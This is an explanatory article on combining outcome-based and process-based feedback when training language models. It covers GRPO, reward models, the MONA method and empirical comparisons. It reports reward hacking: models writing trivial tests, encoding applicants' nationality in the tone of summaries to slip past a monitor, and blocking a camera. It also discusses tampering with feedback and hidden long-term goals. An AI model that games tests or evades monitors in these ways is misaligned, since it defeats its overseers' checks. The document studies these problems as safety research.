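# Combining outcome-based and process-based feedback when training AI systems

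## How a system learns from judgments of its results and of its steps

Developers often train AI systems by letting them attempt a task and then scoring the attempt. Outcome feedback is based only on the final result, such as whether an answer is correct or whether a program passes its tests. Process feedback is based on the individual steps the system took. Developers can combine the two, much as a teacher marking an exam can give marks for both the answer and the working.

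The right mixture of outcome-based and process-based feedback is still unsettled. The choice resembles an older problem in economics, where an employer who can't watch everything a worker does has to decide whether to pay for results, observed work, or some of both.

Most of the research is on language models, which produce text in small pieces called tokens and can write out their working before answering. Each line of that working counts as a step.

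### Four pens and two pads

Suppose a system is asked how much change a customer gets from £30 after buying four pens at £3 each and two pads at £5 each. The solution has three steps: finding the cost of the pens, finding the cost of the pads, and subtracting both from £30. The system attempts the problem three times.

| Solution | Pens | Pads | Change | Outcome score | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
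| A | £12 | £10 | £8 | 1 | 1 |
| B | £14 | £8 | £8 | 1 | 1/3 |
| C | £12 | £10 | £7 | 0 | 2/3 |

Every step of Solution A is correct. Solution B overprices the pens by £2 and underprices the pads by £2, so the two errors cancel. Its third step correctly subtracts £22 from £30 and gives the right answer. Solution C gets both costs right but makes a mistake in the subtraction. The outcome score is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the step score is the share of steps that are right.

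Solution A gets the top score under both kinds of feedback, but they rank B and C in opposite orders. Outcome feedback gives B full marks and C nothing, while C's step score is twice B's. A developer who combines the scores has to choose a weight for each, and those weights determine which of these two flawed solutions scores higher overall.

Solutions like B occur in practice. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained language models on grade-school math problems and gave one especially bad example in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. In the problem, someone goes out three times a day, changes face mask twice on each outing, and needs masks for two days. The model's working includes the claim that there are "2 days in a day", but it then multiplies six by two and gets the correct answer, 12.

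B's step score of 1/3 depends on the scoring convention. Uesato and colleagues asked people to find the first major mistake in a solution, then counted that step and everything after it as wrong. Under that rule, B would score 0 because its first step is wrong, and C would keep its 2/3. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the probabilities together. If those estimates were perfect, a single wrong step would make the product zero, so B and C would both score 0. The step score therefore always puts B below A, but whether it puts B below C depends on how the steps are combined. The table uses the plain share of correct steps because it keeps the arithmetic simple.

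### Policies, samples and rewards

Reinforcement learning is training by trial, score and adjustment. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates it with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat reads the temperature, turns the heater on or off, and earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first it switches the heater more or less at random. Over many attempts it settles on a rule, called its policy, of turning the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

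A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model solving arithmetic problems, Uesato and colleagues treat the problem plus the steps written so far as the situation, and the next step as the action. Because the policy assigns probabilities, running it three times on the pens problem can produce A, B and C. Each complete run is a sampled solution, and the training procedure gives it a number called the reward.

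How does a number change what the system writes next time? A language model contains a very large set of adjustable values, its parameters. For any solution it has written, calculus gives the direction in which to nudge those parameters so that the same solution becomes more probable. The basic family of methods, policy-gradient methods, multiplies that direction by a number for how good the solution was:

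change in parameters ∝ (how good it was) × (direction that makes it more probable)

A positive number makes the solution more likely in future and a negative number makes it less likely. Zero leaves things as they were.

That formula doesn't account for why the solution was good. If B receives a positive number, every part of B becomes more probable, including the line that prices four pens at £14. Working out which steps caused a good or bad result is called credit assignment, and a single score at the end helps very little with it. Repetition helps somewhat. Pricing the pens at £14 will usually lead to a wrong answer, so that step should become less probable overall, but only over many samples.

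### Group-relative training

A raw reward of 1 or 0 poorly measures how good a solution was. A correct answer is more informative when the system nearly always fails the problem than when it nearly always solves it. Raw rewards are also never negative, so training doesn't directly make wrong solutions less likely. Developers usually fix both problems by comparing each reward with what the system normally gets on that problem. Proximal policy optimization, an older method, estimates this normal level with a second model, typically about as large as the system itself.

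*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. The system writes a whole group of solutions to one problem (64 in the paper's own training run), and the group's average serves as the normal level. Each solution then gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

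The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. If A, B and C form a group and have outcome scores of 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 2/3 and the standard deviation is about 0.47. A and B each get an advantage of +0.71, and C gets −1.41. Training therefore makes A and B more likely by equal amounts, and C less likely.

The step scores of 1, 1/3 and 2/3 also have a mean of 2/3, but their standard deviation is about 0.27. The same formula gives advantages of +1.22 for A, −1.22 for B and 0 for C. Step scores therefore push B down as hard as they push A up and leave C where it was, whereas outcome feedback pushes A and B up equally.

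If every solution in the group earns the same reward, the formula gives each one an advantage of zero, and the system learns nothing from that problem. With outcome rewards, the formula also gives every step of a solution the same advantage, so the method has no explicit way to tell the steps apart. *VeriGate* (2026) gives both limitations as reasons for adding feedback on steps.

Dividing by the spread also enlarges the advantages on problems where nearly all the solutions are right or nearly all are wrong. In a group of 64 solutions, a correct one gets an advantage of 1 if 32 are correct, but about 7.9 if it is the only correct one. A variant of the method, Dr. GRPO, drops the division to remove this effect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that this weakens the push from a rare success on a hard problem, which may be exactly the solution worth learning from. Both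 versions normally limit how far a single update can move the policy.

*DeepSeekMath* also has a process version of GRPO. It scores every step separately, normalizes those scores across all the steps in the group, and then adds to each step's score the normalized scores of the steps after it. In the pens example, six of the nine steps are right and three are wrong, so a right step's normalized score is +0.71 and a wrong one's is −1.41. After the addition, B's three steps receive −2.12, −0.71 and +0.71, and C's receive 0, −0.71 and −1.41. C's second step, which correctly prices the pads at £10, gets the same −0.71 as B's second step, which wrongly prices them at £8, because the total for C's step includes the score of the wrong step after it. Scoring steps separately makes credit assignment finer, but a correct step can still be penalized for a later mistake.

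### Models that predict the feedback

When training problems have an answer key, outcome scores are easy to get because a program can compare the system's answer with the key. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO this way, with a reward of 1 if the answer matches and 0 otherwise. But there is no key when a user brings a new question, and there is rarely one for steps. In these cases, developers use reward models, which learn to predict the score.

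An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained on final-result labels to predict whether a solution will turn out correct. Uesato and colleagues trained theirs by giving every step of a sampled solution the same label, based on whether the solution's final answer matched the answer key. All three steps of B would be labeled "correct", including the £14 for pens, and all three steps of C would be labeled "incorrect". Any one label may mislead, but across many solutions the ORM learns something like the chance of reaching the right answer from each point.

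A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step of a solution. Its labels come from judgments of the steps, which people made in the early work. Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step positive, negative or neutral, with neutral covering steps that were subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor idea. Their training set holds 800,000 such labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Uesato and colleagues had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions, after discarding about a fifth of what they had collected because annotators disagreed too much or the problems were ambiguous.

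A PRM is useful because it uses a limited number of human judgments to score solutions that nobody has read. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes human labels for steps as reliable but expensive and hard to scale, and reinforcement learning produces new solutions far faster than people can read them. The scores from a PRM and an ORM are both predictions, though, and either can be wrong about a particular solution.

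### Where the feedback enters

Feedback can shape what a system produces at three points, and both kinds can enter at each of them.

One is imitation, in which developers show the system worked solutions and train it to make each token of them more probable. Uesato and colleagues treat this as process feedback when a person wrote the working, because the system then has every step to copy. The people who write these examples must produce hundreds of tokens per problem, compared with one to four for a final answer alone. Imitation can also use outcome feedback. The system writes many solutions, a program discards those with wrong answers, and the system trains on the rest. In the pens example, this filter would leave A and B, while a filter that kept only solutions with every step right would leave just A.

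Another is the reward in reinforcement learning. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish the two kinds of reward by timing. An outcome reward is zero until the end of the solution, when the whole score is given, while process rewards are given along the way. The two can also lead to different ways of searching for solutions to reinforce. In their outcome version, Uesato and colleagues had the system write 96 complete solutions to a problem and picked the one with the highest ORM score. In their process version, the system wrote 96 candidates for the first step, kept the one with the highest PRM score, and repeated this for each later step until it reached an answer or had taken 15 steps. They then trained the system to imitate the resulting solutions, so imitation and reinforcement learning are not sharply separated.

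Finally, feedback can be used after training, in best-of-N selection, where the system writes N solutions and a reward model chooses one. This doesn't change the system. Lightman and colleagues tested their reward models only in this way, with one fixed system writing all the solutions, and deliberately left reinforcement learning aside. Given finished copies of A, B and C, a perfect ORM could not separate A from B, since both end in £8, but a perfect PRM would choose A.

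A system can also choose without a reward model by taking the most common answer, which here is £8, by two votes to one. Uesato and colleagues then picked at random among the solutions that gave the winning answer, so here the customer would have an even chance of seeing solution B.

### What it costs to check a result

All of this assumes that a person or a program can tell whether the final result is good, which is much harder for some kinds of work than for others.

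A program can instantly compare a system's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run the system's code against a set of tests and count the failures. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI systems that act on their own, therefore lists low cost and high reliability as the main advantages of outcome rewards. Liu and colleagues add that such checkers need an answer or a specification to check against, which in other domains may be missing, expensive to obtain or hard to verify.

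The effects of a policy recommendation may take years to appear, and by then many other causes will also have influenced them. Finding out whether a proposed line of research was worth pursuing can require running the experiments, which is most of the work. Most of the problems Lightman and colleagues used had answers that a program could check, but they did not expect this to remain true in more complex domains.

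## Judging a step on its merits or by where it leads

Solution B to the pens problem wrongly prices the pens at £14 and then the pads at £8. The second step is wrong as arithmetic, but it makes a right answer far more likely, because once the pens are priced at £14, pricing the pads at £8 is nearly the only way to end up with the right change. If the system finished the solution many times from each point, it might reach the right answer in 5% of attempts starting just after the £14, and in 95% starting just after the £8.

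A person checking the arithmetic would mark that step wrong, but a program counting the right answers reached from it would give it nearly full marks. People call both methods process feedback because both score individual steps, but the person rewards a step for being correct, while the program rewards it for leading to right answers.

### Two standards for a good step

An overseer, meaning whoever supplies the score, can judge a step by approval or by progress. With approval, the overseer reads and understands the step, then approves or rejects it before anyone knows where it leads. With progress, the overseer scores the step by the chance of a good result after it, or by how much the step raised that chance. Progress scores arrive at every step, which helps with credit assignment, but they are based entirely on final results, so any fault in the check on the final answer carries over to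 every progress score.

An overseer can still consider the future when approving a step, as a chess teacher approves of a move because it should help later in the game. The two standards differ in whether a step's actual consequences can change its score. Suppose a step has a side effect that the overseer didn't foresee and that happens to improve the final result. Its progress score rises, but its approval score doesn't change, because the overseer judged only what they could understand at the time. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) sets the same condition, that approval should not depend on directly observing what the system's action led to.

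Human labels often reflect both a step's own merits and where it leads. Uesato and colleagues told annotators to mark a step as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if nobody could then reach the correct solution without undoing it. The annotators had a correct solution to refer to, but they had to judge by reading whether a step was a dead end. Nobody continued the solution from that step to check, so their labels count as approval.

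### Cases near the line

Even a PRM trained on human labels, which looks like the clearest example of approval, may learn partly from results. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* describes the benefit of process supervision as training a model to reason in a way "endorsed by humans", but a PRM only predicts what people would endorse. Uesato and colleagues had so few step labels that they started their PRM from the parameters of their ORM, which had already learned to predict right answers. Results can also leak in through the labelers, who may judge the steps themselves or defer to what they know about how such steps turn out.

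A PRM can also learn from automatically generated labels. Math-Shepherd, a method from 2024, has a model finish a partial solution several times and labels the latest step by how often the model reaches the right answer, so the label measures where the step leads. Under these labels, B's £8 for the pads would count as an excellent step. Farquhar and colleagues list Math-Shepherd among the methods that their condition rules out.

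Training a model to imitate solutions that were filtered by their final answers is easy to mistake for process feedback, because the training code might be identical if an expert had chosen the solutions by reading them. Uesato and colleagues therefore classify a method by the whole procedure that produced its data, much of which may never appear in code.

The hardest case is a manager who approves a plan because of a profit forecast. One example from Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), writing for Ought, the research organization behind the AI research assistant Elicit, is a business adviser. In the outcome version, developers train the adviser on actual returns. In the process version, it imitates decisions that look good to a person before the results are known, and that person can use AI tools to examine each decision thoroughly. They also describe a version in between, which narrows the options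 to those that look about equally good beforehand and then lets a black-box predictor of long-term metrics choose.

Under the test above, a manager gives approval by working through the reasons behind a forecast and finding them sound. If the manager reads only the bottom line, and it comes from a model that analysts fitted to past profits, then past results determine the judgment. This is still milder than rewarding realized profit, since the plan's own consequences can't raise its score. But the system is now rewarded for plans with any feature that the model associates with profit, including features the manager would object to.

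### The argument that approval is safer

Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons for preferring process feedback. The first is that results are hard to check on long-range tasks. They point out that people already trust some work without having seen similar work succeed. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. The second reason is safety. Uesato and colleagues make a narrower version of the safety argument that covers only tampering, where a system corrupts the source of its own feedback. The argument needs several premises, and someone could reasonably deny any of them.

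Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that a system scored on results gains from corrupting the measure. Nobody can write down an aim such as avoiding side effects people would dislike if they understood them, they argue, so developers have to use proxy measures that don't fully separate what seems good from what is good. If compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution is the easiest way to raise the measure, a capable enough system will eventually do it. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to maximize its users' total satisfaction. It could raise their reported satisfaction by influencing them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy.

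Developers could repair the measure after tampering, but only if they detected it, and it is hard to see how anyone would show that an assistant had changed what its users want. The premise is also weaker where the measure is reliable and complete, and Uesato and colleagues themselves recommend outcome feedback in those cases.

The central claim is that a system scored on whether each step is approved gets no reward for the step's later effects. If users rate each action separately, the assistant may still take an action that shifts their preferences, but the shift won't raise that action's reward, so it won't cause training to strengthen the habit.

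This holds only if approval is independent of later results, and it may not be, because overseers learn from experience. A rater who notices that pushy emails bring in sales may start approving them, and after a few months the approvals would carry much the same information as the sales figures. Training would then reward whatever increases sales, only with a delay.

Later effects can also influence a step's reward through the way the training algorithm assigns credit, even when the overseer scores every step purely on its merits. The process version of GRPO credits each step with the scores of later ones, so a system gains from an early step that makes later steps easier to get past the overseer. Uesato and colleagues avoided this in their process-based training by treating each step as a complete episode with its own reward.

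The argument also assumes that overseers can tell good steps from bad ones, and they can't judge methods they don't understand. A developer can give outcome feedback on a chip layout using measurements such as power consumption and area, but has to know how to lay out a chip to give process feedback. Stuhlmüller and Byun propose breaking long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own. Their example is finding out whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The system clarifies the question, searches for papers, checks whether each one is a randomized trial on similar people, discards those that aren't, and summarizes the rest. Someone with modest training could check any of these steps. A literature review can be divided this cleanly partly because researchers have spent decades standardizing it, and many tasks haven't been standardized in this way.

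Even if overseers judge every step correctly, approved steps can add up to harm. Uesato and colleagues warn that innocuous-looking decisions can have large effects in aggregate. They give this as a reason developers can't simply patch outcome measures, but it applies to approval as well. A lender could approve a thousand individually defensible refusals and end up shutting a whole district out of credit. Training on approval removes the reward for steering toward such a result, though it could still happen by accident.

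Finally, developers have to be willing to use the method even though it may perform worse. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that developers can almost always do better on any single metric by training the whole system on it, but this blurs the separate roles of the system's parts. Computer vision and language processing had already moved to this kind of training. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that a process-based system could avoid it by having one part propose changes and another reject any that blurred the parts' roles. A reader of the forum version asked why the people maintaining the system would keep such a rule under strong pressure to optimize for results. The objection is a good one, because the safeguard depends on people who have a reason to remove it.

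### MONA and the next step

Farquhar and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, turned the argument into a training method and tested it. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The optimization is myopic because training adjusts each step using only the reward for that step. The approval is non-myopic because the overseer thinks about the future when scoring. Leaving out any discounting of later rewards, the two objectives are:

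ordinary reinforcement learning: choose step *i* to maximize *r*ᵢ + the expected sum of *r*ᵢ₊₁, *r*ᵢ₊₂, and so on to the end

MONA: choose step *i* to maximize *r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ

Here *r*ᵢ is the immediate reward, and *A*ᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In ordinary training, the model learns which steps lead to reward later by trying them, but under MONA the overseer has to predict this.

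MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which getting an undeserved reward requires at least two steps. The paper's main theorem identifies what each kind of training gives the system an incentive to control. In a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects, the system has an incentive to control something if a path runs from its current step, through that thing, to a reward in its objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward. In MONA, they stop at the present state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The system therefore has no incentive to set up a hack for later, but it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

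The team compared the methods in three environments designed to make hacking possible. In the two that used language models, both methods received the same rewards, including step scores. The methods differed only in whether the reward for a later step could influence an earlier step.

**Writing tests and then code.** A version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was the share of the tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so to leave room for training to improve it, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution.

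After about 500 training steps, the system trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was cheating blatantly. For a problem about sorting numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged. The tests were all correct, so they earned a good score, and the program passed every one. Later in training, the system switched to writing programs that returned a constant. The system trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. MONA gave it no incentive to choose easy tests, because the program's reward couldn't affect how it learned to write them. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less of the reward used in training but did better on held-out tests that the system hadn't written.

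**Reviewing loan applications.** The system first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers rigged the data so that the rewarded decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Cash flow predicted the rewarded decision only 70% of the time. The system received +1 for the rewarded decision and −1 for the other, so if it relied on cash flow alone, it could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

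MONA reached roughly that ceiling. Ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it, which was possible only by using nationality, yet the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The ordinarily trained system had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but wrote that the same figures left an otherwise identical English teacher with "very little disposable income". When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its reward fell sharply, while MONA's barely changed.

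The monitor may not have caused the system to hide its bias. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the system earned a reward for mentioning nationality, but it still hid that information. They suspect that Gemini already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

The last environment is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The system earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every move. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the intended result is one box. The system can hack the task by parking a box in front of the camera, which lets it push in both. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) analyzed the data that the DeepMind team released from a neural-network version of this experiment. The ordinarily trained system hacked the task in 91.5% of cases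 and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

The grid gives the most striking numbers, but the overseer there had an unusual advantage because Farquhar and colleagues computed its approval from a policy that already performed the intended behavior perfectly. When they added noise to the approval, MONA became less reliable at the task and needed a somewhat longer horizon to do well, meaning that training had to look more than one step ahead. A range of horizons was still long enough for good performance and short enough to avoid the hack, but in practice a developer wouldn't know where that range ends.

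The language-model experiments are better evidence against the common hope that scoring each step prevents hacking. The ordinarily trained systems also received step scores, and they still hacked. The scores gave them an incentive to make each step look good while still working toward the highest total.

### Where the approval comes from

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether short-sighted training is enough by itself, regardless of how the overseer arrives at the score. In the loan environment, they replaced approval of the summary with a progress score. They gave each summary to a frozen model, one that training leaves unchanged, and let it make the decision. The reward for that decision became the summary's score.

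The hacking came back, with the system learning to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Training was still myopic, and the system wasn't coordinating with its own later steps, but it could now earn a reward by influencing the frozen model's decisions. This is the most direct evidence that the two standards for judging a step lead to different behavior, because only the source of the step scores had changed, while their timing and the one-step training stayed the same.

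The paper sets out a range of ways to construct approval, running roughly from the safest to no protection at all:

| How the overseer scores a step | What limits it or goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and asks whether the step helps | The overseer must be able to plan the whole task |
| Predicts how useful the step is if the system carries on | The system can learn only steps whose value the overseer can see |
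| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a successful hack and rate it highly |
| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting reward | The system may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the system finish in a simulator | Only hacks that the simulator can't reproduce lose their reward |
| Lets the system finish in reality | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

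Farquhar and colleagues expect the second row to be the right choice in many cases, and they put the approval in their main experiments there. The manager who trusts a black-box profit forecast belongs in the third row. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might spot the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without learning why the traders predicted a high reward. A more accurate forecast can therefore make the approval less safe if the overseer can't follow the reasons behind it.

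### What can go wrong within one step

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit inside a single step. In the coding environment, the system could write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected output. A chatbot can flatter its user in a single response. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are usually easier to detect, and they advise developers to make steps no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately. For a very capable system, those steps might have to be very small.

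Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, raised a related worry about a version of the idea from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. Byrnes later added a note that the idea is now also called MONA. In Karnofsky's version, the system thinks privately, proposes a step, and waits while a person occasionally audits the proposal before anyone carries it out. Training then adjusts only the thinking that went into that proposal. Byrnes's first reaction was that calling this process-based is "almost a shell game". The list of proposals looks like a process, but each proposal is the outcome of hidden thinking that might last for hours, and an overseer who approves of the proposal hasn't approved of that thinking.

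If a system makes a small, unnoticed grab for money or influence that improves its results, outcome feedback will strengthen that behavior, and the next grab may be bolder. Byrnes came to accept the more limited claim that this escalation can't start if training never passes a reward back through actions in the real world. Auditors would still be training the system to make its proposals look better than they are, but Byrnes considers that much less dangerous than training it to seize resources.

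A system might still acquire long-term goals. Predicting what will actually happen helps it predict what an auditor will approve, because a competent auditor's expectations are at least somewhat accurate. A system that came to care about real consequences would therefore usually do well in audits, and training would reinforce that concern. Its goals might conflict with what the auditor would approve only in some new situation, where a single step could do irreversible damage before anyone could correct the system. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes an incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise create, but can't guarantee that the system won't pursue long-term plans for some other reason.

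This is more worrying the more the system thinks between proposals. If the overseer can read all of that thinking, most of the shell-game objection no longer applies. Byrnes was considering systems that brainstorm at length in ways nobody can follow, and he suspected that limiting the brainstorming would also limit their usefulness.

### What the system loses

MONA will almost by definition earn less of the measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, which directly maximizes it. In the coding and loan environments, the extra reward came from cheating, so losing it was an improvement. But when the reward accurately measures what developers want, earning less of it means worse performance. When the Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. No human overseer would have approved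 it in advance, and Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacks developers could probably still detect and fix.

The MONA paper also proves that a MONA system can outperform an expert, whereas imitation could only match one. Suppose that approval for a step equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after it. The system then picks, at each point, the step that would leave the expert best placed. The expert's own next step is always one of the options, so the system does at least as well as the expert, and better wherever another step is superior. If approval instead reflects the best possible continuation, MONA finds the best possible policy.

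Both proofs assume an overseer who can correctly value any situation the system gets into, and Byrnes doubts that a real one could. He imagines a boss who knows little about a project's details and audits one step at random. A system designing an airplane proposes emailing the bolt supplier to ask what temperature was used to temper the steel. The project might need this step, but the system is optimizing only for how good the step looks, not for whether the project succeeds. The audit would therefore have to pick out this proposal from thousands that look equally sensible, and the boss might have to redo much of the project to do that. Byrnes expects the result to be worse than if the boss had just done the work.

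Byrnes thinks the damage would be greatest for steps that gather information. A system designing a laser sensor might propose spending $225 on a safety standard because it is unsure about a legal limit. The auditor can tell whether they would be unsure themselves, but not whether the system is. Training would therefore favor purchases that look informative to the auditor, which may not be the ones the system needs. Byrnes limits these predictions to powerful future systems that learn somewhat like a human brain. For the AI of 2023, he thought the method might not reduce performance and might even improve it, and he worried that his complaints had good answers he hadn't found.

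His disagreement with the proofs is about how good the overseer's judgment has to be, and there is little direct evidence on that. Heath began to test this by replacing the perfect overseer in the camera environment with a learned one made of two simple classifiers. One predicted the chance of intended behavior, the other predicted the chance of a hack, and the reward was the difference between them. The best run produced no hacking, but the system behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with the perfect overseer.

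That gap could easily mislead in either direction. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of Heath's settings had only one run each. More training might have produced a competent system, or a hacking one. As Heath points out, a system that fails at nearly everything also gets few opportunities to hack, so the zero is weak evidence of safety. The classifiers also learned from examples of hacked behavior, which requires somebody who can recognize a hack, while MONA is supposed to work when nobody can.

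## What comparisons of the two kinds of feedback have found

Researchers have compared outcome and process feedback directly since 2022, mostly on mathematics, where a program can check the answer and a reader can check the steps. Process feedback did clearly better in the best-known comparison, yet developers who train models to reason now usually reward only the final answer. Much of this apparent disagreement arises because the studies trained and measured different things.

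### Similar answers, worse reasoning

Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison, using a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They tracked final-answer error, the share of problems a system gets wrong, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose solutions contain at least one wrong step. In the pens example, Solution C counts toward final-answer error and Solution B counts toward trace error. Only human readers could measure trace error, and they checked 200 solutions from each system.

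The most outcome-based system began as a model with five worked examples in its prompt. It then trained on its own solutions, filtered by their final answers. The most process-based system imitated worked solutions that people had written. Every system made 96 attempts at each test problem and chose one, either by majority vote or with a reward model.

| What the system trained on | How it chose | Final-answer error | Trace error |
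|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

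With majority voting, the system trained on right answers and the system that imitated people got nearly the same number of answers right. But almost one in five of the first system's correct answers had faulty reasoning behind them, compared with about one in nine of the second's.

The trace error figures are uncertain because the readers often disagreed. For the system trained on right answers, trace error was 7.9% if both readers had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough. For the imitating system, the figures were 4.8% and 18.0%. Training on right answers looks worse under either rule, but the difference between 3.4% and 3.8% at the bottom of the table is too small to support a conclusion.

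Sound reasoning also seemed to help when the systems could decline to answer. Uesato and colleagues let them skip the 30% of problems the reward model was least confident about. Final-answer error on the remaining problems fell about fivefold for the system trained on human solutions, but only threefold for the one trained on right answers. This may be because a reward model's confidence is more accurate when the steps it evaluates are reliable, though the researchers did not test this.

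### How an ORM learned to check steps

The system trained on scores from the outcome reward model (ORM) had a trace error of 5.5%, although nobody had labeled any steps for it. The system trained on correct answers had a trace error of 12.4%, with the same kind of reward model choosing its solutions. The feedback for both systems came from the same answer key, but it reached the first system through the ORM.

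Uesato and colleagues traced this to the ORM's predictions, which agreed more with people's judgments of the steps than with final-answer labels, the kind it was trained on. Across 913 steps, the predictions matched people's judgments 85% of the time and the final-answer labels 77% of the time.

An ORM could predict whether a solution is right by solving the problem itself or by looking for mistakes in the steps. Uesato and colleagues suspect that looking for mistakes is easier to learn. The line pricing four pens at £14 will mostly appear in solutions with wrong final answers, so the ORM learns to give it a low score, even in Solution B, whose training label is "correct".

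Timing might explain some of the gap. Solution C's first two steps are right but are labeled "incorrect" because of a later mistake, which the ORM can't predict. But the researchers found a similar pattern when they looked only at the final step, where there are no later mistakes to predict.

Step labels are expensive, so if a reward model trained on answers learns to check steps, developers can get much of the benefit of process feedback without paying for the labels. This works only if bad steps usually lead to bad results. They do in arithmetic, where errors rarely cancel, but manipulating users can raise their reported satisfaction, so a reward model trained on satisfaction scores might learn to rate manipulation highly. For this reason, Uesato and colleagues warned that their result might not carry over to other domains.

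### 800,000 step labels

Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, from a competition-level set called MATH, and far more step labels. Their generator, a model built on GPT-4, wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem. A reward model picked one, and a program checked its final answer. The PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the 500 test problems. The ORM did so for 72.4%, according to Liu and colleagues, which was only slightly better than majority voting. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions available. The PRM also did better on recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition math, getting 72.9% right compared with the ORM's 63.8%.

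Those scores don't isolate the effect of step labels. The researchers had mostly chosen to label solutions that the current PRM rated highly despite their wrong answers, because labeling these improved it the most. The ORM trained on about ten times as many solutions, sampled at random. Solutions like B, which the answer key marks as correct, also made the ORM less accurate.

So they ran a control in which the large PRM stood in for the human labelers. It supplied labels for small reward models, whose base models had used about 200 times less computation in pretraining. All the small models saw the same solutions, with one of three kinds of label:

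- the large PRM's judgment of each step, up to the first mistake
- the large PRM's verdict on the solution as a whole
- a check of the final answer

Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data, from one solution per problem to 200. The large PRM's verdicts on whole solutions came next, noticeably ahead of answer checking. The gap between those two shows how much harm comes from solutions that reach the right answer by luck. Step labels added only the location of the first mistake, so their further gain shows how much that information helps.

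This is the best-controlled evidence that feedback locating mistakes trains a better reward model. One limitation is that a small process reward model (PRM) may learn to match a larger PRM's labels more easily than human labels.

Lightman and colleagues believe that their results fit with the earlier ones, because Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 step labels. In the controlled comparison, process feedback did better whenever the amounts of data were equal, but a small amount of it did only about as well as a large amount of outcome feedback. Lightman and colleagues also wrote that the safety benefits of process feedback come with a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. Their experiment does not fully support this claim, because they trained only the judge, not the system that wrote the solutions.

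### DeepSeek-R1 and the turn to outcome rewards

In January 2025 DeepSeek released a reasoning model whose success pushed the field toward outcome feedback. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an initial version, R1-Zero, which the team trained from a base model without imitation. They used the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, rewarding the model for correct results and for following a set format. R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school math competition. DeepSeek-V3, a conventional chat model built from the same base, solved 39.2%. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage to prevent reward hacking.

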